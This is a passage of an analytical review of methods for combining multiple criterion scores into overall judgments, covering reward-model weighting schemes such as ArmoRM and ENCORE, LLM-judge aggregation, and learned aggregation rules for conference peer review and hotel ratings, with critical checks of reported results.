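The idea came from an observation about safety rules. The researchers took about 70,000 pairs of responses with human preferences and had a version of Llama 3 rate every response from 0 to 1 on ten rules, such as respect for privacy and rejection of hate speech. They measured each rule's accuracy as how often the response people preferred had the higher rating. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.93 over the combined data. The correlation was −0.94 with a smaller rating model and more responses, and −0.89 when they extended the list to 20 rules.

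These correlations are strong, but each rests on only 10 or 20 rules, all about safety. Li and colleagues suggest that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing, and they prove that a rule whose ratings are unrelated to people's preferences gets almost no weight in Bradley–Terry training. But evenly spread ratings can still be informative. If good responses were spread evenly over the top half of the scale and bad ones over the bottom half, entropy would be at its maximum, yet the rule would always rate good responses above bad ones. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore an empirical pattern, which could fail for other kinds of ratings.

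The method also changes the weights only mildly. A rule with 80% of its ratings at one level and 10% at each of two others gets 1.6 times the weight of a rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five levels. On a scale with 11 levels, one rule can get at most √11, or about 3.3, times the weight of another.

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, published version) compared several ways of weighting the ten rules on RewardBench's safety tasks. The table shows accuracy overall and on the two task sets where the methods differed most. DoNotAnswer contains questions that a model should refuse, and the other set contains harmless questions that can look dangerous.

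| Weights | DoNotAnswer | Harmless questions | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three draws | 81.6% | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Gate, as in ArmoRM | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

The gate beat equal weights by half a point, or about four of the 740 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ENCORE beat equal weights by 22 tasks, but 17 of those came from DoNotAnswer, which has only 136 tasks.

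The researchers repeated the test with a different starting model and report 83.1% for ENCORE and 77.7% for equal weights. The ENCORE figure is doubtful because the task scores printed beside it average 87.3%, not 83.1%, and are identical to those of another variant in the first experiment. Equal weights also did worse than random weights (80.6%) with this model. The researchers did not test the gate on it.

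Li and colleagues argue that learned weights often generalise poorly and need recalibration for each new dataset. They give no experimental evidence for this, and in their comparison the learned gate did no worse than equal weights.

### Ten AI judges and fourteen simulated people

ArmoRM and ENCORE predict which of two responses people prefer. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, predicted an overall score instead. They took 2,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback and had ten AI judges each rate every answer on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. The overall scores they tried to predict also came from a language model, which played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each answer, one character chosen at random gave a score from 0 to 10.

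They fitted two kinds of aggregation rule on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. A *generalised additive model* transforms each judge's score with a separate smooth curve and adds the results, so a step from 1 to 2 can count for more than a step from 3 to 4. A small neural network can also let the effect of one quality depend on another. R² is the share of the variance in the overall scores that a method explains.

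| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Mean of ten judges, with a fitted straight line | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The researchers put the gain from learning at about 15%, comparing the last two rows with the rescaled mean. More than half of this gain comes from the fitted line, which raises R² from 0.498 to 0.544. The line only stretches and shifts the mean, so it ranks the answers exactly as equal weights do. The additive model adds only 0.031, which may come partly from unequal weights and partly from the curves. A regression with ten separate weights would help to separate these two effects, but the study doesn't include one. The neural network adds a further 0.003, which is negligible with 400 test answers, so there is no sign that the qualities interact.

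R² depended more on which score the model had to predict than on the rule for combining the qualities. When the researchers averaged all 14 characters' scores for each answer, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695. When they fitted a separate model to each character, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Characters disagree a lot, and no rule could predict that disagreement in a random character's score from the answer's qualities alone.

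Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them too harsh or too generous. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the fitted rules stayed fairly stable. That stability is useful if someone needs scores on a fixed scale, but the drop in R² exaggerates the problem for ranking, because if every judge becomes equally harsh, the mean's R² falls although the order of the answers stays the same. The fitted rules were more vulnerable to bad training targets, and their R² fell below 0.40 when half of the simulated people gave systematically biased scores.

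A language model supplied every score in the main experiment, so these results show how well one set of model judgments predicts another. People may combine the qualities differently.

### Can the weights be read as importance?

One aim of ArmoRM was to make reward models easier to understand. If a score was 40% helpfulness and 60% length, a developer could see that length counted too much and change the weights. Developers can inspect the predicted ratings in this way, but the weights are harder to interpret.

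In the model's documentation, Wang, Xiong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest coefficient by magnitude, 0.199, is for code complexity, although the request doesn't involve code. The next largest are −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following.

Such results are possible because ArmoRM learned to predict code complexity only from examples about code, so nothing in training makes its prediction meaningful for prompts without code. The gate can still use that prediction if it helps predict preferences. Also, when two ratings are almost the same, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the score, so the data can't determine how much weight each should get.

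The weights ArmoRM gives its 19 dimensions vary by prompt, so a single summary of them would also be misleading. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, therefore treats the dimensions separately when it examines individual qualities.

Sprejer and colleagues also ranked their judges by importance. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, and honesty, harmlessness and depth of explanation ranked lowest. They worry that ignoring harmlessness could be dangerous. But their measure is one minus the p-value, which reflects how confidently the model detects an effect, not the size of the effect. Honesty may rank low because truthfulness covers much of it, and harmlessness because few of the answers were harmful. The ranking was stable over 20 runs, but those runs varied the model's settings, not the answers.

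Fitted weights can recover the true ones when graders add up points and the record shows which points they gave. *Autorubric* (2026) used exam answers that teaching assistants had marked against a list of criteria, without a record of how many points each criterion was worth. A regression of the total marks on the criteria gave weights close to 1 or 2 points each, in line with the marking scheme. It explained at least 98.5% of the variance on three of the four questions, but only 54% on the fourth, mainly because the graders had given 13 students full marks without ticking any individual criteria.

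### Do the weights hold on new data?

The clearest recent evidence for learning the weights comes from *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing tasks in online retail. It compares weighted scores with human preferences, and fits one set of weights for all tasks, one for each category of tasks and one for each task. The table lists its results with those for ArmoRM and ENCORE. The figure for equal weights in the last row is calculated from the reported gain of 6.44 points.

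| Test | Equal weights | One learned set | Learned, varying by prompt or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM on RewardBench | not tested | 84.9% | 89.0% |
| ENCORE's safety tasks | 85.5% | not tested | 86.0% |
| E-commerce writing | 82.5% | 85.2% | 89.0% |

In the writing tasks, a single learned set of weights raised agreement by about 2.6 points over equal weights. Separate weights for each category brought agreement to 87.1%, and separate weights for each task added almost two more points. The last two figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same agreement scores to decide how much the tasks should share their weights.

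The full gain is available only for tasks that already have preference labels. For a new task, a developer has to use the weights of its category or the general set. ArmoRM's gate produces weights for any prompt, including those from new tasks, but the weights may be poor if the prompt is unlike those in training.

ArmoRM did much worse on later benchmarks than on RewardBench. It had scored 92.2% on RewardBench's safety tasks, but on the harmlessness categories of *RMB* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, it picked the better of two responses 51% to 85% of the time, depending on the category. Skywork, a reward model of the same size that gives one overall score, did better in every category, scoring 73% to 89%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested whether reward models score correct answers higher than incorrect ones in mathematics, science, coding and similar tasks.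 ArmoRM had scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, but in this test it averaged 0.599 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

These tests were harder, and the failures could come from the predicted ratings as well as the weights. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that other reward models also scored much lower on its new tasks than on the original benchmark. A fair test of whether ArmoRM's weights transfer would use the same predicted ratings throughout and compare equal, fixed and prompt-dependent weights on new kinds of prompts, but none of these benchmarks does this.

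*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one shared model on ratings and preferences together to improve its predictions of both, whereas ArmoRM learns the ratings first and then the weights. The shared training improved the predicted ratings, with 20,000 rated examples instead of ArmoRM's 585,400. The paper also reports that existing methods for preventing reward models from being exploited perform poorly on data unlike their training data.

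Other methods let the weights depend on the ratings as well as the prompt. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a small network takes the scores and the types of criteria as input and gives each criterion a positive weight. The learned weights improved results on new examples from the same dataset, but the researchers warn that the weights require labelled data and overfit easily. When weights depend on the scores, a better score on one criterion can also lower the total by changing the other weights, which cannot happen with fixed positive weights.

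## IJCAI 2017 peer review: learning one rule from reviewers who weigh criteria differently

ArmoRM learned its weights from preference labels pooled from many raters, as if they all weighed the qualities alike. Reviewers at scientific conferences weigh them differently. One may care most about novelty and another about sound experiments, and since a paper usually has only three or four reviewers, whether it is accepted can depend on who they are. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) tried to remove this luck by learning one rule from the reviews of IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference. They proved that only one way of fitting the rule meets three reasonable conditions. But the proof assumes that reviewers agree on every criterion score, and critics later showed that the conditions fail without that assumption.

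### Same instructions, different weights

Lee (2015) named this problem *commensuration bias* in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*. Commensuration means converting different qualities into a single scale, and reviewers do it differently even with identical instructions. A few reviewers who insist on extensive experiments may reject a highly novel paper that most of their colleagues would accept.

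Lee also uses the term for weights that reviewers share but that work against the aims of science. In a regression on 32,546 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a one-point difference in the score for approach, which covers the methods, was associated with a 6.7-point difference in the overall score, compared with only 1.4 points for innovation. (Reviewers use a nine-point scale, but the NIH multiplies the average overall score by ten, which probably explains the 6.7.) Lee argues that innovation should count for more if a funder mainly wants new discoveries. Learning one rule from the reviewers can even out the differences between them, but the rule will still include any weighting they share.

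A simpler remedy is to give reviewers less to weigh, as the journal PLOS ONE does by asking them to judge technical soundness and leave out importance. A funder can also use a coarser rating scale so that more proposals tie, and its staff can then break the ties by a policy such as favouring innovation. According to *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2021), the journal version of the IJCAI study, the organisers of OSDI 2006, a computer systems conference, calculated overall scores as a weighted sum of the criteria instead of asking reviewers for them. This applies the same weights to every paper, but the organisers have to choose them. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, argues that grant reviewers often cannot avoid the bias.

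### A rule written by the organisers

The chairs of AAAI 2013, another large AI conference, wrote their own rule for turning reviewers' scores on eight criteria into a recommendation. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on technical quality, experiments, formal analysis, clarity, how new the question was, how new the solution was, how many people the paper would interest, and its likely impact. The chairs preferred exciting but imperfect papers to safe but solid ones, so their rule made a paper a "strong accept" if it had at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s.

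Under this rule, a paper with a 5 on any one of the eight criteria, such as clarity, and 2s on the rest is a strong accept, while a paper with 4s on all eight is not. No weighted sum with positive weights can reproduce this. Averaged over the eight possible places for the 5, the first paper has 2.375 points on each criterion and the second has 4, so the first must score lower in at least one of the eight cases.

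The rule is also very generous. Of the 390,625 ways to score a paper without giving a 1, 98% include a 5 or a 6. Reviewers do not use these combinations equally often, so the share among actual reviews was surely lower.

Noothigattu and colleagues report that the rule did not work well and that many reviewers chose not to follow it, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing a function of eight variables by hand. A reviewer who thought a paper clear but dull would also have had reason to ignore an instruction to accept it.

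The chairs' preface to the proceedings, published by AAAI (2013), is more positive about the process as a whole. The chairs looked more closely at papers with at least one very high and one very low score, instead of averaging across criteria. They accepted 203 of the 690 submissions and write that this approach helped them find "diamonds in the rough". Averaging would have made these papers hard to distinguish from mediocre ones.

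### Fitting one function to all the reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues learn the rule from the reviews. Each review consists of a rating vector x and an overall recommendation y. They assume that each reviewer applies some monotone function, so a paper with scores at least as high on every criterion never gets a lower recommendation from that reviewer. They look for the one monotone function f that comes closest to all the recommendations.

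A monotone function is much more flexible than a weighted sum. With a monotone function, a criterion can matter only when its rating falls below some level, or novelty can count only when the methods are sound. The function can also rank either (4, 2, 2) or (2, 3, 3) higher, because neither vector is at least as high as the other on every criterion.

"Closest" needs a definition. If y_ia is reviewer i's recommendation for paper a, the researchers minimise

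L(p, q) = { Σᵢ [ Σₐ |y_ia − f(x_ia)|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

The inner sum combines one reviewer's errors over the papers they reviewed, and the outer sum combines the results across reviewers. A larger p gives more influence to a reviewer's biggest errors, and a larger q gives more influence to the reviewers whom the function fits worst. Suppose the function misses one reviewer's two recommendations by 3 and 4, and another's by 0 and 5. With p = q = 1, the loss is the total of the errors, 12. With p = 2 and q = 1, each reviewer contributes 5, so the loss is 10. With p = q = 2, the loss is √50, or about 7.1, and minimising it is the same as ordinary least squares.

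Reviewers often contradict each other, so the function has to compromise. Suppose one reviewer rates a paper (7, 6) and recommends 5, while another rates a different paper (6, 6) and recommends 7. A monotone function can't match both recommendations, because it can't score the first paper below the second. With p = q = 1, giving both papers the same score, anywhere from 5 to 7, produces a total error of 2. The researchers break such ties by choosing the solution whose scores have the smallest sum of squares, which here gives both papers a 5.

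The learned function then converts each review's criterion scores into a new recommendation, and the paper's score is the median of these recommendations across its reviewers.

### Three axioms and the median

Nobody knows the correct recommendation for a paper, so the researchers couldn't choose p and q by testing predictions. Instead, they used a method from voting theory and asked which values satisfy certain axioms. To keep the requirements clear, they stated the axioms for a special case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores. Reviewers then differ only in how they turn those scores into a recommendation.

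*Consensus* requires that if all reviewers recommend the same score for a paper, the paper gets that score. *Efficiency* requires paper A to score at least as high as paper B if, after each paper's recommendations are sorted from lowest to highest, A's are at least as high as B's at every position. *Strategyproofness* means that no reviewer can bring the final scores closer to their own true recommendations by reporting false ones. The theorem is that L(p, q) satisfies all three only when p = q = 1.

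L(1, 1) works because the median minimises total absolute error. Suppose three reviewers recommend 3, 4 and 8. The median is 4, which gives errors of 1, 0 and 4, for a total of 5, while the mean is 5 and gives a total of 6. If the third reviewer exaggerates and reports 10, the mean rises to 5.67, closer to the 8 that this reviewer wanted, but the median stays at 4. The reviewer could move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would take it further from 8.

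The other two axioms follow easily. If all recommendations are equal, the median equals them too. If each value in one sorted list is at least as high as the corresponding value in another, its median is also at least as high. With an even number of reviewers, the tie-breaking rule selects the lower of the two middle values.

Every other choice of p and q fails at least one axiom, and small examples are enough to show it.

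| Loss | Recommendations | Resulting scores | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| q above 1 | one paper: 1 and 0 | 0.5, or 1 if the first reviewer reports 2 | strategyproofness |
| q = 1, p = 2 | first paper: 2, 0, 0; second paper: 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 and 0.30 | efficiency |
| q = 1, p infinite | first paper: 0, 2; second paper: 1, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | consensus |

In the middle row, surprisingly, the first paper has the better recommendations but the lower score. With p = 2 and q = 1, each reviewer's two recommendations form a point on a plane, here (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The final scores are the coordinates of the point with the smallest total distance to these three, called the Fermat point. If the first reviewer raises the 2 without limit, the first paper's score approaches only 0.29, while the second paper's approaches 0.50. The same failure occurs for every finite p above 1 if the first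 reviewer's recommendation is high enough.

In the last row, only each reviewer's largest error counts. Many pairs of scores then have the same loss, and the tie-breaking rule picks one that gives the second paper 0.5, although both reviewers recommended 1.

### What the rule would have changed at IJCAI

The IJCAI data cover 9,197 reviews by 1,725 reviewers of 2,380 papers, about 94% of all submissions. Reviewers scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10 and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale. The conference accepted 649 of these papers. When the researchers used the learned rule to pick the same number, 79.2% of their picks were papers the conference had accepted, so the rule would have replaced about 135 accepted papers with rejected ones.

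This overlap measures how much the decisions would change, but not whether they would be better. Noothigattu and colleagues believe they would be, because the rule represents the whole community's opinion, and they did not try to maximize the overlap. Testing that belief would require an independent assessment of the 270 papers on which the two lists differ.

Commensuration bias may also explain only part of the difference, because programme committees consider the text of the reviews and the discussion as well as the scores. The researchers did not compare L(1, 1) with the simplest alternative, which is to rank papers by the median of the reviewers' own recommendations. They did compare it with other losses, and some of these changed the selection almost as much.

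| Compared with the L(1, 1) selection | Papers in common |
|---|---|
| L(2, 1) | 96.1% |
| L(3, 1) | 92.3% |
| L(2, 2), least squares | 88.0% |
| L(1, 3) | 82.7% |
| L(3, 3) | 82.1% |
| Papers that IJCAI accepted | 79.2% |

Ties probably affect these figures too. When all recommendations are whole numbers, L(1, 1) with this tie-breaking rule also gives whole numbers. The median of three to five whole numbers is either a whole number or halfway between two consecutive ones, so the 2,380 papers share at most 19 different scores. The cutoff for acceptance therefore almost certainly falls inside a large group of tied papers. The overlap depends partly on which of those papers the researchers counted as accepted.

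The learned function missed reviewers' own recommendations by an average of 0.47 points out of a possible 9. The researchers take this as a sign that it represents the community reasonably well. But five criteria with ten levels each allow 100,000 rating vectors, far more than there are reviews. If only one reviewer gave a certain vector, and no similar review conflicts with it, the function returns that reviewer's recommendation. The error for that review is then zero, even though the result reflects one person's opinion, including any bias, rather than the community's.

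Noothigattu and colleagues reply that overfitting is not a concern, because the function is meant to sum up the opinions in these reviews, not to predict new ones. That is a fair point about prediction, but it doesn't solve the problem of vectors with a single review. Kitch and Shah (2026) warn in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that minimising the loss alone can overfit small samples. Using their own method, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions at ICLR 2026 would change without commensuration bias.

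The number of reviewers per paper also affects which papers the function selects. When the researchers refitted it using one random review per paper, it selected only about 60% of the papers it had selected using all reviews.

The fitted function also gives some idea of what IJCAI reviewers valued. The researchers held three criteria at their most common scores and varied the other two. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear effect. Writing and relevance had little effect except at the extremes. For example, very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped it. A weighted sum can't capture this pattern because it gives writing the same weight across the whole scale.

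### Flagging reviews at AAAI 2022

The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method more cautiously, to find reviews that needed a second look. Reviewers again scored eight criteria and gave an overall recommendation. Gouk and Shah report in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence* that in 177 reviews, the recommendation differed from the one given by the learned rule by at least 2 points on a ten-point scale. The largest difference was 7 points. The organisers notified the senior reviewers in charge of those papers, whose role is similar to a journal associate editor's. The report doesn't cover how many decisions changed as a result.

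*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) uses the L(1, 1) loss as a measure of subjectivity. A higher loss suggests that evaluators differ more in how they turn criterion scores into an overall score.

### When reviewers also disagree about the criteria

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism in *No Agreement Without Loss*. They mainly object to the special case behind the axioms, in which all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, which they call the Objectivity Assumption. Noothigattu and colleagues had been open about this assumption. Their theorem depends on it, although their method can run without it.

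Barceló and colleagues first show that when the assumption holds, the scores depend only on the reviewers' recommendations, not the criteria. Each reviewer is already consistent, so requiring f to be monotone never changes the result. The theorem therefore concerns how to combine several people's recommendations for a paper, and it does not help decide how much novelty should count relative to soundness.

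Even for combining recommendations, the median produces ties too easily. Recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 have the same median as 8, 8, 9 and 8, although reviewers clearly liked the second paper better. The means are 6.75 and 8.25. Barceló and colleagues therefore propose a stronger axiom, *consistency*. If two papers' recommendations are sorted, and one paper's are at least as high at every position and higher in at least one, that paper must receive a strictly higher score. L(1, 1) violates this axiom, while least squares and every other loss with finite p = q > 1 satisfy both consistency and consensus.

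But Barceló and colleagues prove that reviewers can manipulate any rule that satisfies consensus and consistency and whose scores change smoothly with the recommendations. For example, suppose the rule takes the mean, you think a paper deserves 5, and the other reviewer recommends 6. If you report 5, the score is 5.5, but if you report 4, the score is 5. Choosing a rule that exaggeration can't move therefore means accepting some ties.

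Their second set of results shows that without the Objectivity Assumption, all three original axioms fail for every finite p and q. Consensus can fail under L(1, 1) with just one criterion and two reviewers, as in this version of their example with numbers filled in.

| Review | Criterion score | Recommendation | Fitted recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1, paper A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewer 1, paper B | 6 | 7 | 4 |
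| Reviewer 2, paper A | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewer 2, paper B | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Both reviewers recommend 4 for paper A and 7 for paper B. But reviewer 2 gives higher criterion scores, and the function can't assign a 6 a higher recommendation than a 7. It therefore lowers reviewer 1's recommendation for B to 4, and B ends up below 7. There is only one criterion, so the reviewers differ in how they use its scale, like the film raters in Raban's example, and not in what they think matters. The method treats this difference as a contradiction.

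Efficiency fails in a similar way. In an example with least squares, two papers both have recommendations of 1, 4 and 6, but one scores 4 and the other 3.33. This happens because some of their reviews share a rating vector, and the function has to give those reviews the same value.

Barceló and colleagues accept the objection that these axioms are unfair tests when criterion scores differ, because they consider only recommendations, and they restate the axioms. The restated consensus axiom applies only if reviewers agree on both the criterion scores and the recommendation, and the restated efficiency axiom applies only if one paper is at least as good as the other on both. L(1, 1) and least squares both satisfy these two axioms, so they no longer single out L(1, 1). The restated consistency axiom fails even for losses that satisfied the original one.

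Strategyproofness is harder to repair. Suppose reviewer 1 gives paper B a criterion score of 6.9 and recommends 8, while reviewers 2 and 3 both give paper A a 7 but recommend only 4. The function can't assign a higher recommendation to 6.9 than to 7, and two reviews outweigh one, so it lowers reviewer 1's recommendation for B to 4. If the other two reviews of B have fitted recommendations of 4 and 8, B's median is 4. If reviewer 1 had given B a 7.1, the recommendation would have stayed at 8 and the median would be 8. Raising one criterion score by 0.2 therefore doubles the paper's score, and an even smaller increase from just below 7 to just above it would do the same.

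Barceló and colleagues find this jump especially disturbing because the method was supposed to make decisions less arbitrary. Their argument is purely mathematical and doesn't show how often such jumps happen in real reviews. IJCAI's scale had no fractions, so the smallest possible change was a whole point. One reviewer should have less influence where many reviews have similar combinations of scores, so the risk of a jump is greatest for unusual combinations.

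### A linear alternative

Barceló and colleagues return to weighted sums as a possible remedy. Their method fits a separate weighted sum, with no negative weights, to each reviewer's recommendations. It then combines the reviewers' weights into one set and their criterion scores for each paper into one rating vector. The paper's score is the weighted sum of that vector, using the combined weights. If p and q are finite and above 1, scores no longer jump, and the restated consistency axiom holds as long as every criterion matters to at least one reviewer.

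However, the method no longer satisfies even the restated version of consensus, because a weighted sum can't match every recommendation exactly. It can also still be manipulated, for the same reason as before. Barceló and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept, since the IJCAI results suggest that reviewers' rules are not linear.

Fitting a separate function for each reviewer also requires more reviews per person than conferences have. IJCAI used five criteria, so each reviewer's function has six numbers to estimate (five weights and a constant). But 692 of the 1,725 reviewers, or 40%, wrote fewer than six reviews. For most of them, many different sets of weights would fit equally well, so the promised stability would depend on an arbitrary choice among those sets. Barceló and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by assuming that everyone reviews every paper. Noothigattu and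 colleagues had already rejected separate functions for each reviewer because there was too little data.

The original theorem is still correct for the case it describes, and it gives a good reason to use the median when several people judge the same paper and some may exaggerate. It gives much less reason to prefer L(1, 1) for learning how criteria should combine, because in real reviews the criterion scores differ and L(1, 1) is no longer strategyproof. The argument for one shared rule doesn't depend on the theorem, since applying the same function to every review is fairer to authors even if the function is imperfect. Flagging reviews is safer than replacing recommendations, because if the function makes a sudden jump, a flag only takes up some of a senior reviewer's time, while a replaced recommendation could get the paper rejected.

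## ICLR 2026 and hotel reviews: is overall judgment a weighted sum?

In a weighted sum, an extra point for soundness adds the same amount to the overall score whether the rest of the paper is poor or excellent. The monotone function fitted to the IJCAI reviews doesn't have this restriction, but it can overfit where few reviews share a rating vector. Kitch and Shah developed a method that can fit a weighted sum, a monotone function, or something in between, and used it to test whether overall ratings of hotels and conference papers behave like weighted sums. The ratings don't quite fit a weighted sum, but a weighted sum predicted them only slightly less well than a monotone function did, and some of the departures from it may not change how items rank.

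### A monotone function pulled towards a straight line

Given each review's rating vector x and overall rating y, Kitch and Shah look for a monotone function f and a linear function g, which is a weighted sum with no negative weights plus a constant. They choose both to minimise

average of (f(x) − y)² over all reviews + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all distinct rating vectors

The first term measures how badly f fits the reviews, and the second measures how far f is from linear. f can be any monotone function if λ is zero, but must be linear if λ is infinite. The squared errors are meant to make the estimates accurate, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues chose absolute errors to satisfy their axioms.

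In between, the pull toward the linear function is strongest for rating vectors that few reviewers gave. Suppose there are 800 reviews with 50 distinct rating vectors, λ is 1/16, and the linear function gives a certain vector a 5. Ignoring the monotone constraint, if one reviewer gave that vector and recommended 8, the two terms count equally and f is 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8. If nine reviewers gave it and recommended 8 on average, f is 7.7.

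Kitch and Shah choose λ by a form of cross-validation. They fit the function to three quarters of the reviews with each of 20 values of λ, keep the value that best predicts the remaining quarter, and then refit on all the reviews. For a vector that no reviewer gave, they use the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings that monotonicity allows.

They prove that, despite this flexibility, the method's error is at most a constant multiple of a fitted weighted sum's error when the true rule is linear. For any other monotone rule, the error approaches zero as reviews accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow. Apart from logarithmic terms, halving the error can take 8 times as many reviews with three criteria and 64 times as many with six.

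Simulations with two criteria on a five-level scale agree with the theory. When the simulated preferences were linear, the weighted sum and the new method had about the same error, even with 50 reviews. When the lower of two weighted scores decided the rating, the weighted sum's error was 1.2 times as large as the new method's with 50 reviews and over 13 times as large with 1,000.

### Preferences that no additive model can fit

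Researchers often extend the weighted sum by giving each criterion its own curve, adding products of criteria, or transforming the final score. Kitch and Shah prove that for some monotone preferences, the error of all these extensions stays above a fixed fraction of the error from guessing, however much data there is. That fraction may be tiny. When ratings run from 0 to 1, the proof guarantees a mean squared error of at least 1/18,432, which is a typical miss of only 0.7% of the scale. The true worst case may be larger, but the theorem alone gives little reason to abandon weighted sums.

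A related result concerns rankings, and a small case shows how additive models fail. Write each paper's scores as (soundness, novelty), and suppose readers rank four papers like this:

(1, 2) < (2, 1) < (3, 1) < (2, 2)

Raising soundness from 1 to 2 lifts the first paper past the whole list, while raising it from 2 to 3 covers only the middle step. In an additive model, the improvement from 1 to 2 must therefore be worth more. But suppose readers also rank

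(2, 2) < (1, 3) < (2, 3) < (3, 2)

By the same reasoning, the improvement from 2 to 3 must now be worth more. A monotone function can produce both orders, but an additive model can't, because it gives each improvement in soundness the same value at every level of novelty. Kitch and Shah use this conflict to build larger examples in which any additive model misranks at least a fixed share of all pairs.

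Fitted weights can also be misleading about which criterion matters more. Suppose a design succeeds only if it is both feasible and novel, so the two criteria matter equally. Of 50 designs, 10 are both, 30 are only feasible and 10 are only novel. A regression without a constant then gives novelty a weight of 0.43 and feasibility 0.14. Feasibility gets the lower weight because 30 feasible designs failed, compared with 10 novel ones.

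### Hotel reviews: the same gain measured against two baselines

Tripadvisor guests can give a hotel one to five stars overall and for each of value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. Kitch and Shah took 332,349 reviews from 2019, fitted both kinds of function to 80% of them and tested the fitted functions on the rest.

*Prediction error* is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual overall rating. Part of it is unavoidable, because two guests who give identical scores on all six criteria may still give different overall ratings, and any function must predict the same rating for both. Kitch and Shah estimate this *irreducible error* by finding the monotone function that best fits the test reviews themselves and measuring the error that remains. The rest of the prediction error is the *reducible error*, which a better function could remove.

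| 2019 hotel reviews | Weighted sum | Monotone function | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.245 | 0.217 | 12% |
| Irreducible error | 0.204 | 0.204 | none |
| Reducible error | 0.041 | 0.013 | 69% |

Both reductions come from the same improvement of 0.028. It looks small as a share of the prediction error because more than 80% of that error is disagreement between guests. The typical miss falls from 0.49 to 0.47 stars, which hardly matters for predicting one guest's rating. The typical distance from the best monotone function falls from about 0.20 to 0.11 stars, which matters more for understanding how guests in general combine the criteria.

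The 69% may be slightly too low, because a function fitted to the test reviews also fits some of their chance variation. This makes the irreducible error too small and both reducible errors too large by the same amount. Separate analyses of business, couples' and family trips found reductions of 54% to 61%. Two other flexible monotone models, a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees, also had lower error than the weighted sum, so the gain comes mainly from the more flexible shape. Kitch and Shah did not test equal weights.

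A straight line seems to fail because the overall rating rises quickly as a poor score improves and then levels off. In the fitted function, with the other criteria at three stars, the gain from one star to two is largest for service, and the gain from four to five is almost zero for every criterion plotted. An additive model with a curve for each criterion could capture this pattern without interactions.

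### ICLR 2026: improvements count for more in better papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, received 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions in 2026. Reviewers scored contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and chose an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Cross-validation selected λ = 0, the setting with no pull towards a linear model. The fully linear model had the largest error of any setting on held-out reviews.

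This is good evidence that the rule isn't exactly linear, but it doesn't show a large departure. Three criteria with four levels each allow only 64 combinations of ratings, so each combination has over a thousand reviews on average, enough to detect even a slight departure. In the reviews from 2023 to 2025, the monotone function reduced prediction error by only 1.8% to 4.5%. In 2025, the typical miss fell from 1.13 to 1.12 points. None of these gains was statistically significant, but Kitch and Shah compared separate error bars for the two methods, and comparing the methods' errors review by review would be a more sensitive test.

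The clearest departure from linearity in the 2026 reviews is that an extra point on one criterion raises the predicted rating more when the other two scores are higher. The average increase is about 0.4 when the other scores are 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they are 3 or 4.

One simple rule that reproduces both averages, invented here for illustration, uses products of the scores for contribution (c), soundness (s) and presentation (p):

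rating = 2 − 0.2(c + s + p) + 0.2(cs + cp + sp)

An extra point for presentation then adds 0.2(c + s) − 0.2, which is 0.2 if both other scores are 1 and 1.4 if both are 4. Two papers with the same equal-weight total can now get different ratings.

| Paper | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Total | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5.6 |
| Uneven | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |

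The balanced paper wins because each of its strengths makes the others count for more. Unequal weights could break this tie, but they can't favor balance in general. A weighted sum would rank (3, 3, 3) above all three of (4, 4, 1), (4, 1, 4) and (1, 4, 4) only if each criterion weighed more than the average of the other two, which is impossible.

However, the same two averages can also come from a rule that has no preference for balance. If T is the equal-weight total, the rule

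rating = 3.2 − 0.7T + 0.1T²

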